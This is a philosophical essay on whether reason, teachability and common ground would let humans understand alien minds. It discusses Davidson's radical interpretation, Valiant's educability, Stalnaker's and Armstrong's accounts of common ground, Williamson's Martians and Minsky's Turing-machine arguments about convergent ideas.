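# Whether shared reason and the capacity to be taught would let us understand alien minds

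## The argument from reason to teaching to understanding

An alien mind is one whose origin and makeup differ greatly from those of a human mind, whether it belongs to an extraterrestrial or a machine. Most alien minds in philosophy are imaginary. Philosophers use them to work out how much of human thinking any thinker would have to share, and whether humans could come to understand a thinker that shared very little.

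One hopeful answer goes by way of teaching. A being with judgement must be able to reason, whoever can reason can follow a lesson, and two parties who can give each other lessons need not remain strangers. In steps:

1. A sapient mind can reason.
2. A mind that can reason can learn from a teacher.
3. Where each of two minds can teach the other, they can build common ground.
4. Enough common ground amounts to mutual understanding.

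If all four hold, any two sapient minds can in principle understand each other, however different their makeup. People often take the first half of this argument for granted. For instance, astronomy lecture notes from the University of Maryland list a capacity for knowledge, reason and abstraction among the relatively uncontroversial marks of any intelligent creature. The notes then go straight to how one generation passes its knowledge to the next.

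Each step of the argument is disputed. Philosophers question the first by asking whether a being could think while rejecting the basic laws of human logic. The second is doubtful if a mind that reasons well about everything else could still never grasp some concepts. Critics of the third hold that teacher and pupil must share certain reactions, assumptions or a language before a lesson can begin. A worry about the fourth is that two parties could agree on a great deal while one has thoughts for which the other has no matching concept. Another view holds that the whole argument is unnecessary, because any mind that humans could recognise as a mind is one they could interpret from its behaviour alone.

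### Reason, sapience and teaching

Sapience is the ability to form judgements and act for reasons, as distinct from feeling or reacting. A cat that bolts at a bang is reacting, while its owner, who shuts the window because there will be fireworks at nine, is acting on a judgement. Reason is the ability to draw conclusions from premises and to revise beliefs when given grounds. Step one is nearly true by definition, since it is hard to see how a being could act for reasons and never draw a conclusion. The definitions don't settle which conclusions it must draw from which premises, which is the subject of the dispute about logic.

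Teaching conveys knowledge or a skill so that the learner can apply it correctly in new cases, whereas training only shapes behaviour. An owner can use biscuits to train a dog to sit on command, but a child who has learned to add can add numbers that no teacher ever mentioned. *Learning from another* (Moll and Kern, 2020) examines a family of theories that rests on much the same difference. According to these theories, animals pick up particular actions and repeat them in similar circumstances, while humans pick up the principle. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave the example of a honeybee, which can inform the hive that there is nectar over there now, but not that food usually lies two miles north-west.

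Moll tested this in humans by asking four-year-olds to get an object out of a narrow tube, with water nearby. On their own, the children did not know what to do. Hearing about one person who had used water on a similar problem mostly did not help. But when an adult told them the general fact that water can serve as a tool, most of them poured it in and floated the object up. So small children can take a principle from a single sentence and apply it, but other reasoners might not be able to. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, whom Moll and Kern discuss, think that evolution prepared humans for this. Eye contact, raised eyebrows and a high-pitched voice mark a demonstration as a lesson, and the infant expects by default that the lesson will apply to other objects and occasions. An alien could reason very well without that expectation and see a human demonstration as just another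 human action.

Moll and Kern go further, arguing that human learning, concepts, reflection and the bond with a teacher belong together as features of a self-conscious kind of life. They deny that human learning is an ordinary animal capacity with one of the others added to it. An alien that was self-conscious in the same way might have all of these features. But if Moll and Kern are right, we cannot assume that a mind with reason can be taught in every kind of life.

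### Common ground

Common ground is what two parties both take for granted and each assume the other takes for granted. The idea comes from the study of conversation, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed its best-known version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with two cases. In the first, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know this, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she sends them a joint email, and the information becomes common ground between them.

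Stalnaker's account makes this exact. As Armstrong (2023), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Common Ground*, sets it out, a proposition P is common ground between A and B when:

- A and B each accept P;
- each believes that they both accept P;
- each believes that they both believe that they both accept P, and so on without end.

To accept P is to treat it as true for the purposes of the exchange. People usually accept what they believe, but they can also accept something without believing it, as when a pupil goes along with a premise for the length of a lesson.

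Speech adds to common ground only where some already exists. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores. This becomes common ground between them if they already take it for granted that Wilma means what she says and that Betty trusts her. Strangers from different worlds may share no such assumptions, in which case the first lesson would depend on the common ground it was meant to create.

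Armstrong thinks an endless series of beliefs about beliefs is a poor account of common ground. He describes common ground by its function, as a public stock of attitudes that parties use to guide their dealings with each other and update as they go. If an Atlas moth lands in full view on the table of two friends in a coffee shop, its colours become common ground between them, which they would not be if each friend merely happened to be thinking of them. Armstrong argues that many social animals have common ground in this sense without needing to think about one another's thoughts.

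Which step is difficult depends on which account is right. If Armstrong is right, step three is easy to establish because the parties need so little to get started, but step four looks weak, since two animals could have plenty of common ground and hardly understand each other. On Stalnaker's account, common ground already includes a good deal of understanding, because each party must be right about what the other accepts. Step four is therefore safer, and the hard part is reaching common ground.

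### What "understanding a mind" can mean

How much step four promises depends on the sense of "understanding", and there are at least four:

- *Predicting it*: knowing what it will do next.
- *Translating it*: matching its utterances or signals to sentences of one's own.
- *Grasping its concepts*: being able to think its thoughts and use its distinctions in new cases.
- *Knowing what its experience is like*: the thing Thomas Nagel said in 1974 that humans lack in the case of bats.

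A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the next. Beekeepers can predict a swarm without translating anything. An interpreter at a physics conference may use a glossary to translate "spin" correctly without knowing what it is. Someone blind from birth can learn enough about colour to reason about it and correct other people's mistakes without knowing what red looks like.

The argument from teaching concerns the first three senses of understanding. Lessons convey knowledge and skills, and none of the four steps mentions experience, so it would not count against the argument if a human who had learned everything an alien could teach still didn't know what being that alien is like. The argument is stronger for some of these three senses than for others. Common ground about arithmetic would let each side predict and translate the other's arithmetic, but it would be little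 help with any jokes or funerals the other side had. The word "enough" in step four leaves open how far the common ground must extend.

Step three has each side teach the other because teaching in one direction would not ensure that the teacher understood the pupil. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. As *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts, he saw reward and punishment as only part of that education and also considered richer symbolic communication. He allowed that the teacher might not fully understand the machine's internal state, so the machine could do well at its lessons while the teacher learned little about it.

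### Could a non-human be educated at all?

Kant opened his lectures on education by remarking that man is the only creature that has to be educated, and later philosophers of education have barely discussed whether anything else could be. In 2009 one of them, Robert Heslep, argued that an educated being does not logically have to be human. He did so without loosening the concept of education, since the core of his working conception was the notion on which philosophers analysing education had broadly agreed. In R. S. Peters's version, the best known, education passes on something worthwhile, gives the learner understanding of some breadth, and proceeds with the learner's knowing and willing participation. Heslep also examined what place beliefs, reflective intelligence, practical thinking and feelings have in education.

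He concluded that in some contexts it might make sense to call certain non-human entities educated. The non-humans he considered include animals and computers. He noted that some hyenas have a complex social life but little technology beyond claws for digging burrows. He wrote, half in jest, that powerful computers can act from reason, so Aristotle's defence of slavery would not cover them. He left open whether IBM's chess machine, which had played Garry Kasparov, was a person.

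This removes one objection to step two, that talk of educating an alien misuses words. It does not support the claim that anything able to reason can learn from a teacher.

### Valiant's account of educability

That requires knowing what makes a mind teachable. The most precise account is computer scientist Leslie Valiant's *The Parameters of Educability* (2024), a short companion to his book *The Importance of Being Educable*. Valiant defines educability as a capability for acquiring and applying knowledge, and divides it into three parts.

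The first is learning from examples. A learner sees pictures, some of them labelled as elephants, and forms a rule for sorting new ones. In Valiant's own theory of such learning, from 1984, the learner succeeds if the rule is "probably approximately correct", meaning that it is very likely to be right about most new cases, and if the computation needed stays manageable as the required accuracy rises.

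The second is chaining, which joins pieces of knowledge that the learner may have acquired at very different times. Valiant pictures a "Mind's Eye", roughly a working memory, which holds a scene made up of tokens with attributes. For example, one token might be a dog and another a box, with the dog inside the box. A rule that fits the scene updates it, and the updated scene may fit another rule. Planning how to get to dinner works this way. Because learned rules hold only most of the time, a chain from A to B to C gives a probable conclusion rather than the certain one that classical logic would give.

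The third part is taking in explicit instruction, such as a recipe, a formula, a theory or a list of steps. The learner can then apply it without having had the experience behind it. Valiant models this on Turing's universal machine, which can carry out the program of any other machine.

Valiant hypothesises that all three together, and no two of them alone, capture what allowed humans and no other species on Earth to build civilisations. He intends the definition to apply to machines too. The hypothesis remains a conjecture about humans, and he has suggested measuring the trait by giving people an hour of new material and scoring only what they learned in that hour.

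Valiant keeps educability separate from intelligence because he thinks nobody has defined intelligence by what an intelligent being does. In *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, he recalled that Charles Spearman, an early theorist of general intelligence, found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Spearman, he said, almost defined intelligence as the core of that correlation. Valiant makes a similar complaint about "reasoning", because mathematical logic gives a rigorous account of proofs but a much weaker one of human reasoning.

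All this makes it harder to infer teachability from reason. Valiant's *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?* describes chaining as a low-level kind of reasoning that even the simplest animals have, and instruction as the means by which culture spreads and science progresses. Valiant conceded to Carroll that apes can follow some complicated demonstrations, so the boundary is not sharp. Still, many creatures on Earth can reason to some degree even though nobody can explain anything to them.

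A defender can answer that step one meant reason in a fuller sense, which includes revising beliefs when given grounds, and that such a mind is already open to teaching. This seems right up to a point, but a creature might revise its beliefs on every ground it found for itself and never treat another creature's signals as grounds for anything. To rule that out, the defender has to include some openness to others in the definition of reason. Step two then follows easily, but step one becomes a much larger claim about what every sapient mind must have.

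Valiant also partly reverses the order of reason and teaching, because in his view there is no fixed method of reasoning. Chaining is a general mechanism, and the rules it uses (for attributing causes, arguing from what did not happen, doing arithmetic with long numbers or working out probabilities) may be inborn, learned from examples or taught. Some were invented by people and then taught to others. Much of what people call reason would then come from teaching. Two educable minds might have very different rules when they met, but each could perhaps be taught the rules that the other had been taught.

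A teachable being also need not believe its teacher. Valiant's definition doesn't include a check on whether what is taught is true, so an educable being that fends for itself needs some policy about whom to trust. For example, when two adults give different names to an unfamiliar object, children up to age three side with the more familiar adult, even one who has misnamed things before. By five, they prefer a less familiar adult with a better record, and between two strangers with equal records they more readily believe the one whose accent is closer to their own. An alien pupil with a strong enough preference for its own kind could be as educable as any human and still learn nothing from humans. Step two, even if true, shows only that a mind can learn from some teacher, whereas step three requires that it can learn from a particular stranger and teach that stranger something in return.

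## The view that a recognisable mind is an interpretable one

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that humans could interpret any mind they could recognise as a mind. If he was right, we can conclude that reasoning minds can understand each other without first proving that they can teach each other. Anyone with good reason to think that an alien has beliefs and a language would already have begun to work out what it believes and says.

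### From Quine's field linguist to Davidson's interpreter

Davidson started from a thought experiment by his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unlike any known one. The linguist has no dictionary or interpreter, and can only observe what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals turn up. Quine called the project radical translation. He thought that no amount of testing could rule out every translation but one. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a linguist could make either translation fit by adjusting enough of the other translations.

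Davidson kept the linguist's predicament but replaced translation with interpretation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, someone can translate a sentence into a language they don't understand. Radical interpretation is working out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour alone, with no dictionary or prior knowledge of the language. Davidson also gave the interpreter more evidence by supposing that she can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means.

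Interpretation is difficult because people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday case. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. A radical interpreter has this problem with every sentence at once.

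Davidson's way out was to hold one of the two unknowns fixed while solving for the other, a method that, as Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, points out, he took from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. What he held fixed was belief. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter takes the speaker to be largely consistent and largely right about the world. She then proceeds roughly as follows:

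1. She notes which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
2. She assumes that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in the same position. If the speaker holds a sentence true only when it is raining, she takes it to be about rain.
3. She looks for parts that recur in different sentences and for rules on how they combine. Since a speaker can produce endlessly many sentences, she needs a finite set of rules that gives the conditions under which each of them is true. For German, the rules would yield "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white".
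4. She tests the rules on new utterances. When they fail, she changes either the meanings or the beliefs she has assigned, and carries on until the two fit together.

Suppose the speaker is an alien that holds "mib sorra" true when it is raining and "mib tekka" true when it is hailing. The interpreter first guesses that "mib" means "is falling" and that the other two words mean "rain" and "hail". On dry days the alien holds "nu mib sorra" true, and it never accepts that sentence and "mib sorra" together, so "nu" probably means "not". She can now predict that it will accept "nu mib tekka", which she has never heard, whenever there is no hail. Then one dry afternoon the alien accepts "mib sorra" while a sprinkler is throwing water over a garden wall. Either "sorra" covers any falling water or the alien thinks it is raining. She leads it round the wall to see the sprinkler. If it now rejects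 the sentence, she concludes that it was mistaken, and if it doesn't, she changes her translation.

The story assumes that the clicks are utterances and that the interpreter can tell acceptance from rejection. Ellis notes that Davidson simply assumed the interpreter could detect acceptance. With humans, nods and tones of voice help, but deciding which of an alien's movements counts as a nod already involves interpreting the alien. A Davidsonian would probably say that this decision is one more guess, which the interpreter can drop if the theory built on it never works.

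Davidson thought interpretation required charity, because an interpreter who credited a speaker with hardly any true beliefs could not say what the false ones were about. The handout *Radical Interpretation and Alternative Conceptual Schemes* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a coat is brown or grey. To disagree about that, they must agree that there is a coat, that it isn't transparent, and so on. Davidson accepted that several charitable interpretations could fit the evidence equally well. He compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without either being wrong.

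### The case against untranslatable languages

A conceptual scheme is a way of dividing up and describing the world that is supposed to vary between minds or languages. Davidson identified schemes with sets of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A mind with a wholly alien scheme would then have a language that nobody could translate into ours. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, which he first gave as a lecture in December 1973, discusses complete failure of translation and then partial failure.

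A quick argument that interpretation could not fail completely is that anything that persuaded us we could not interpret some activity would also persuade us that it was not speech. Davidson thought this was true, but that merely asserting it would make translatability part of the definition of a language. So he looked for another mark that would identify a language nobody could translate. Believers in conceptual schemes had suggested two, that a language organises the world (or experience) and that it fits it.

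The idea that a language organises the world does not help. A person organises a closet by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts, and could not organise it while leaving them alone. Likewise, an alien language could organise the world only by sorting the things in it, and we could make out how it sorted them only if we could pick out the same things. It might group things we separate, or have words we lack, but we could describe these differences only if we could translate much of the rest of the language.

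As for fitting, Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore be largely true but untranslatable. To make sense of that, we would have to understand truth independently of translation, and he denied that we do. The logician Alfred Tarski had required a definition of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like the one above about "Schnee ist weiss", whose right-hand side translates the German sentence. Davidson thought this requirement captures our best understanding of how we use the concept of truth, and he concluded from it that we cannot make sense of a true sentence that has no translation.

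Davidson also considered whether a chain of translations could lead to a language we can't translate. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood them.

In cases of partial failure, the interpreter understands much of what an alien says but finds the rest bizarre. She can attribute the bizarre parts to unfamiliar concepts or to unfamiliar beliefs, and no evidence can force her to choose. Either way, she can state the difference clearly only by relying on what she and the alien share. Davidson concluded that an interpreter could never have grounds for thinking that a speaker's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike hers.

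It follows that nothing could show us both that a being thinks and that we could never interpret it. Davidson did not conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, thinks that he should have. We can specify the set of all logically possible worlds even though there is only one such set, and Goldberg sees no reason why a single universal scheme should be different. *In defence of a Dogma*, a 2004 article in *Ratio*, instead uses Davidson's own work to construct cases in which every language is translatable but alternative schemes still exist. If those cases are sound, we could translate everything an alien said and still divide up the world differently.

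### Triangulation

The clicking alien already meant something by its clicks. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson asked how words and thoughts come to be about anything in the first place, and teaching is part of his answer.

He held that the simplest thoughts are about whatever typically causes them. The thought that there is a cow is about cows because cows typically cause it. But the light reaching the eye and the pattern it makes on the retina also typically cause that thought, as do events that took place before there were any cows. Something has to pick out the cow from this long chain of causes.

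Davidson argued that it takes a second creature to settle what the first is responding to. Suppose a child and her father are looking at a cow, and each responds to both the cow and the other person. Lines drawn from each of them towards what they are responding to would meet at the cow, not at anyone's retina. Davidson called this triangulation and described it as a simple kind of lesson. The teacher rewards the learner for making similar sounds in situations that the teacher finds similar. Later the learner makes those sounds in situations that she herself finds similar. If the two sort situations in much the same way, their responses converge on a shared object.

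On this account, the child's sound has no meaning until her exchange with her father gives it one. The first rounds are closer to training than to teaching, since rewards shape her sounds before she has any knowledge to apply. This may help with an objection from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Davidson thought that the meaning of each sentence depends on the rest of the language. Dummett replied that a child would then have to learn the whole language at once, although everyone learns a language bit by bit. A Davidsonian can say that the early sounds become words with definite meanings only as the child learns more of the language.

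Davidson's view is partly encouraging for contact with aliens, because he denied that two parties must speak alike to communicate. If one of the last two people on Earth spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, they could still come to understand each other. He thought the same might be true of two speakers whose vocal cords were so different that neither could make the other's sounds.

A less welcome consequence of Davidson's view is that a mind could not exist in permanent isolation. If a planet's single enormous inhabitant had never met another creature, he would deny that it had thoughts, however ingenious its behaviour, just as he denied that a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone could have a language. This is hard to believe, and his argument may not be strong enough to establish it. *Davidson's second person* (1997), an article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*,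 argues that Davidson failed to show that only someone who has interacted linguistically with another can have a language, although he supplied many of the materials for a better argument. Davidson wrote that his reasons for tying thought to language were nothing like a proof, and that they rested partly on what we know about creatures like us.

Triangulation also seems to allow for minds that humans could not interpret. Two aliens might both see a similarity between situations that seem to humans to have nothing in common. They could teach each other words for those situations, and by Davidson's account the words would have a meaning. Davidson said that if we did not find others' responses similar, we would have no reason to claim that they were responding to the same things as we are. Even if he is right, this limits what humans have reason to claim, and the aliens could still teach each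 other.

A first meeting between two species is also not much like teaching a child to talk. In *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, the philosopher Martin Stokhof observes that a child learning to talk necessarily has less authority than the adult teaching her. When she calls a horse a cow, her father corrects her and she accepts the correction. Between two adult strangers, neither has that authority, and each could reasonably think the other had made the mistake.

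### Understanding without translating

Howard Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) argues that Davidson's case depends on confusing understanding with translation. Bilingual people don't translate as they talk, so they may well understand expressions that have no equivalent in their first language. Babies learn a language with no earlier one to translate it into. An adult can also learn a new language by living among its speakers, whether or not it translates into the old one. So an interpreter could come to understand an alien language without translating it, and report that much of it can't be translated into English.

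Sankey thinks that charity doesn't guarantee translation, because an interpreter can take the alien to be mostly right while working entirely within the alien's language. He also thinks charity is the wrong rule for scientific theories, because many past theories were profoundly mistaken. The chemists who spoke of "dephlogisticated air" were sometimes referring to what we call oxygen, but the phrase belongs to a false theory and has no equivalent in modern chemistry.

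Davidson could accept much of this. He never denied that translation can fail locally, and historians can use the ordinary English they share with those chemists to explain what dephlogisticated air was supposed to be. The point about bilinguals counts against his talk of translation but hardly damages the view that any recognisable mind is interpretable, since a person who has learned an alien language by living with aliens has interpreted them. Sankey's examples support a version of that view in which people can learn through teaching and immersion what a phrase book could not convey.

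Sankey does argue against the view itself, on the grounds that people can recognise a language without understanding any of it. They can recognise a code before they break it, and travellers can tell that the people around them are speaking the local language. Scholars knew that the clay tablets found on Crete in 1900 bore writing, though no one could read their main script, Linear B, until 1952. But in all these cases the observers knew that humans had produced the signs, and they already understood a lot about humans. Someone who found regular marks on a rock on another planet would have no such background, and the marks might be the tracks of a feeding animal. Sankey's examples show that we can recognise particular utterances as language without interpreting them, but not that we could recognise a whole mind that way.

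### Williamson's Martians

In 1987 Timothy Williamson argued that Davidson's view ties truth to what humans happen to be able to grasp. Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, reconstructs his argument in order to answer it. Williamson supposed that a cat has a few simple thoughts, but that its brain could never cope with complex numbers. Humans are the cleverest creatures on Earth only by accident, so there could be Martians with thoughts as closed to us as ours are to cats. Their language might include everything that humans can say as a small core, with the bulk of it unintelligible to us. (Thomas Nagel made a similar point by comparing us to people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine.)

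This leaves Davidson with a dilemma, because he held that every truth can be expressed in some language and that humans could in principle understand every language. Either humans are potentially omniscient, or "truth" means truth of a kind that humans can grasp, which makes it relative to one species.

Mantykoski accepts potential omniscience and tries to show that it is harmless. He argues that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality does not, and that all users of language are equally rational. Cats are a poor comparison because Davidson thought that creatures without language have no thoughts at all. Martian concepts might be too complicated for us in practice, just as many English speakers may be biologically incapable of following an article on quantum chromodynamics, even though it is written in English. Martians could likewise add their own terms to English, and humans could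 in principle learn the resulting language. If Williamson meant instead that Martian communication is as far above language as language is above purring, Mantykoski says that it is not a language and that truth has nothing to do with it.

The first reply concedes a lot, because writing a Martian word in English letters does not help anyone understand a concept that a human brain cannot hold. The language would be interpretable "in principle" even if no human ever interpreted most of it. The second reply makes Davidson's conclusion true by definition, which he had tried to avoid. Still, Mantykoski is right that Williamson's Martians are not wholly alien, because the two languages share a core. Davidson allowed for breakdowns in translation that are "local enough" but did not say how large they could be. This matters because if most of the language can be untranslatable, we might recognise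 a mind and understand very little of it.

### Grounds for believing in thoughts one cannot think

Williamson's Martians speak fluent English, and they tell us that only their more childish expressions have English equivalents. Davidson replied to the Saturnian case that we would start to doubt our translation, but that reply seems less convincing here. Charity means counting speakers right in most matters, so if the Martians have proved reliable on every subject we could check, we have a reason to believe them about this one too. A Davidsonian could answer that we understand the report only in outline, since we can't say which thoughts it is about, but even an outline gives us grounds for believing that the thoughts exist.

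The example works because the Martians understand us better than we understand them. Davidson's lecture sets such asymmetries aside in a parenthesis. Gao (2026), in *Communication with the Incommensurable*, an honours thesis at Kenyon College, argues that this was a mistake. Gao suggests that one side might be completely unable to translate the other, even though the other could translate it. The side that cannot translate could still attribute reason and language to the other based on perceptual cues and complex, patterned behaviour. Gao agrees with Davidson that recognising an alternative scheme takes some common ground, but they disagree about whether that ground must be linguistic.

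Behaviour without testimony is weaker evidence of reason. Termites build elaborate mounds, but few people credit them with judgements. An alien's behaviour would be evidence of reason only if it changed sensibly when circumstances changed. To see that a change was sensible, an observer would need some idea of what the alien was trying to do, and would therefore already have begun to interpret it. This is a fair Davidsonian reply to Gao, but it shows only that the observer must understand some of the alien's aims, and the observer might still be unable to understand the thoughts behind them.

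Two people arguing online in 2012 tested the same question on a case with no testimony. An observer watches two aliens who are visibly cooperating. He tries repeatedly, in different ways, to work out the thought behind their cooperation, and always fails. One person in the argument, who believed that aliens could have thoughts the observer was unable to understand, said that each failure was further evidence that this was one of them. The other said that nobody could ever have a reason to believe that, because to see the aliens as thinking at all, the observer must assume that they live in the same world as he does, share many of his beliefs about it and are largely rational. Whatever supports those assumptions is also a reason to expect that he can understand them.

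The sceptic about this argument offered a counterexample. Suppose you write a belief on a slip of paper and show it to Sam, who is honest and a good judge, and Sam tells me it is true. I now have reason to think it true without knowing what it is. His opponent answered that I do know something about the belief: Sam can judge it, and it probably follows from beliefs that Sam and I share. The sceptic agreed, but said that in this sense he also knew something about the colour of his opponent's socks, since they were probably not transparent.

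Earlier in the exchange, the defender had made his own concession, about a machine that can use only propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". The machine is watching aliens who also use first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". He conceded that humans, who can use both, could establish that the machine is unable to think what the aliens are thinking. He insisted only that the machine itself could never have reason to believe this. But it seems that a trustworthy human could tell it, and it would then be in the same position as we are with the Martians.

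By the end, the defender and the sceptic agreed that anyone faced with an apparently thinking alien should assume that its thoughts are intelligible and keep trying to understand them. They still disagreed about what it would mean if the attempts never succeeded. The defender believed that anyone who had managed the first step could understand the rest, given a patient alien and unlimited time, as long as the alien's logic was not itself alien. The sceptic thought that an alien thought he couldn't think would be no more surprising than an alien stomach that digested food he couldn't, since brains and stomachs both evolved for particular conditions. The sceptic had the stronger argument. If an observer understands nearly everything else the aliens do, he has ample reason to believe that they are thinking this time too, and that his failure to understand them reflects his own limits.

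### From no evidence to no such minds

Even if Davidson was right that we could never have evidence of a mind we cannot interpret at all, such minds might still exist. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that to think about someone's concept of red, I need the concept of red myself. So either I have the concepts that make up an alien's scheme, in which case it is not truly alien, or I can only point at the alien and say "that scheme", without any conception of what I am talking about. McGinn infers that humans cannot form the idea of a radically alien scheme, but he allows that beings with completely different concepts may exist.

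Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that a meaning no one could interpret would not be a meaning at all. He held that meaning is public, so that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means and believes is all there is to know. Sankey objects that Davidson treats a test for recognising a language as an account of what a language is. A language might divide up the world in a way that no human could detect and still be a language.

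Saying that meaning is public also leaves open who the interpreter is. *Radical Interpretation and Alternative Conceptual Schemes* asks whether someone whose native language was very different from English might interpret the same alien sentences differently from an English speaker. If so, the fact that English-speaking interpreters always find familiar beliefs would show nothing about what the aliens believe. One could reply that public meanings are the same for every competent interpreter, but Davidson had not shown that human and alien interpreters would agree.

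Ellis asks the prior question of why Davidson thought that radical interpretation could reveal the nature of belief. In an early article Davidson wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but he later gave this up. Without that claim, we can learn about all minds from the conditions for successful interpretation only if all minds are interpretable. Ellis finds no argument for this assumption in Davidson's work that doesn't already rely on it, though he takes no position on whether it is true. Many philosophers would reject it, especially those who regard beliefs as inner states that behaviour reveals only in part. They can accept that an interpreter must find an alien largely reasonable and largely right in order to understand it, and still think that she might fail to understand an alien that does have a mind.

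## The view that independent minds reach the same simple ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued from how minds develop, whereas Davidson argued from what it takes to interpret someone. Minsky predicted that humans and aliens could converse because they would have arrived separately at many of the same ideas. He called his arguments very weak and said he would write as though things were clearer than they are.

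Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. His aliens are therefore a narrower group than sapient minds in general, some of which might never do so.

### Scarcity and simplicity

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky's *economics* principle is that these limits force any intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, along with some way of remembering procedures that worked.

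Minsky's case for objects is the clearest. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) possible combinations of features. A creature that remembered each scene only as a whole would practically never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it instead picked out things that stay the same while their surroundings change, what it learned at one river crossing might help at the next. Minsky defined causes as the features that best predict which actions will bring something about. Goals let a creature decide how to spend its time and split a hard problem into easier ones. He admitted he could not prove that every alien would solve problems by splitting them up, but he knew of no other method with comparable power.

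He also thought that this way of thinking had shaped grammar, with nouns for objects and verbs for changes. He thought we say "It soon will start to rain" because speakers look for a cause even when nobody is responsible. The example is weak, because Italians understand the weather just as well and say "piove", which has no subject. The economics principle doesn't depend on this example.

Minsky's *sparseness* principle is that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will usually be identical. He compared certain ideas to islands because anything that does a similar job to one of them is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. Evolution produces simple things first, so minds that develop on different planets should reach these same ideas.

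### The smallest machines

Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and rewriting one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Very small ones have two internal states and two symbols, such as a blank and a mark. The table has one entry for each of the four combinations of state and symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, so there are eight possible entries per combination and 8^4, or 4,096, possible machines.

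Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list all possible machines, starting with the smallest, and got through a few thousand. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most soon fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. A single rule is enough for this: if the cell is blank, write a mark and move right. Minsky saw these counting machines as the seeds of arithmetic. He argued that any different way of counting would need a far more complicated machine, so a growing mind would almost certainly find ordinary counting first.

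The physicist Stephen Wolfram later made a much larger survey, of machines that have a tape extending in only one direction and no instruction to halt. He read what was on the tape as a binary number and asked what each machine did to it. Wolfram Science's *One-sided Turing machines*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), reports that of the 4,096 two-state machines, 17 add one to the number, another 17 subtract one, and none adds two. Of the nearly three million three-state machines, 8,934 add one, 14 add two and none adds three. Machines that add one are therefore far more common than machines that add two or three. This supports Minsky's belief about counting, although among the two-state machines counting down is as common as counting up.

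The same survey is evidence against sparseness as a general principle. The two-state machines compute 351 different functions, and Wolfram found that two machines quite often compute almost the same function. If Minsky were right about simple processes in general, such close matches should be rare. Most of the machines shuffle digits in ways that have no standard mathematical meaning, and a human had to decide that these were less interesting than counting.

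Larger machines are also more varied. Wolfram reports that about five in every million four-state machines produce patterns that look random in many respects. In another of the book's notes, *History of Turing machines*, he remarks that Minsky's group had not looked at enough examples to find such complex behaviour.

A search through systems of axioms had similarly mixed results. A collaborator of Wolfram's, quoted in the LessWrong post *thoughts the unreasonable effectiveness of maths*, describes listing possible systems in order and having a computer prove theorems in each. Most systems were barren. Group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) appeared at around number 30,000, Boolean logic at around 50,000 and set theory at around 800,000. Between them there seemed to be thousands of "alien" systems that no mathematician had studied. A blind search would evidently find other kinds of mathematics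 as well as ours. However, evolution does not search blindly, and a creature that has to divide food has more use for arithmetic than for most axiom systems.

### Arithmetic with a number missing

Minsky also invited readers to remove a number from arithmetic, say 4, and keep everything else. The sum 2 + 2 then needs a new answer, say 5. Adding four twos one at a time now gives 5, then 7, then 9, but adding them in pairs gives 5 + 5, which is 10.

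Making 5 + 5 equal 9 would fix this, but other sums would then be wrong and need fixing too. The repairs end only when every number from 5 upwards has replaced the one before it, so that 5 behaves exactly as 4 used to and only the names have changed.

Merging two numbers works no better. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, but people use one every day to tell the time, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Minsky's thesis was that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. Clock arithmetic is neither, although it is worse than ordinary arithmetic for counting objects.

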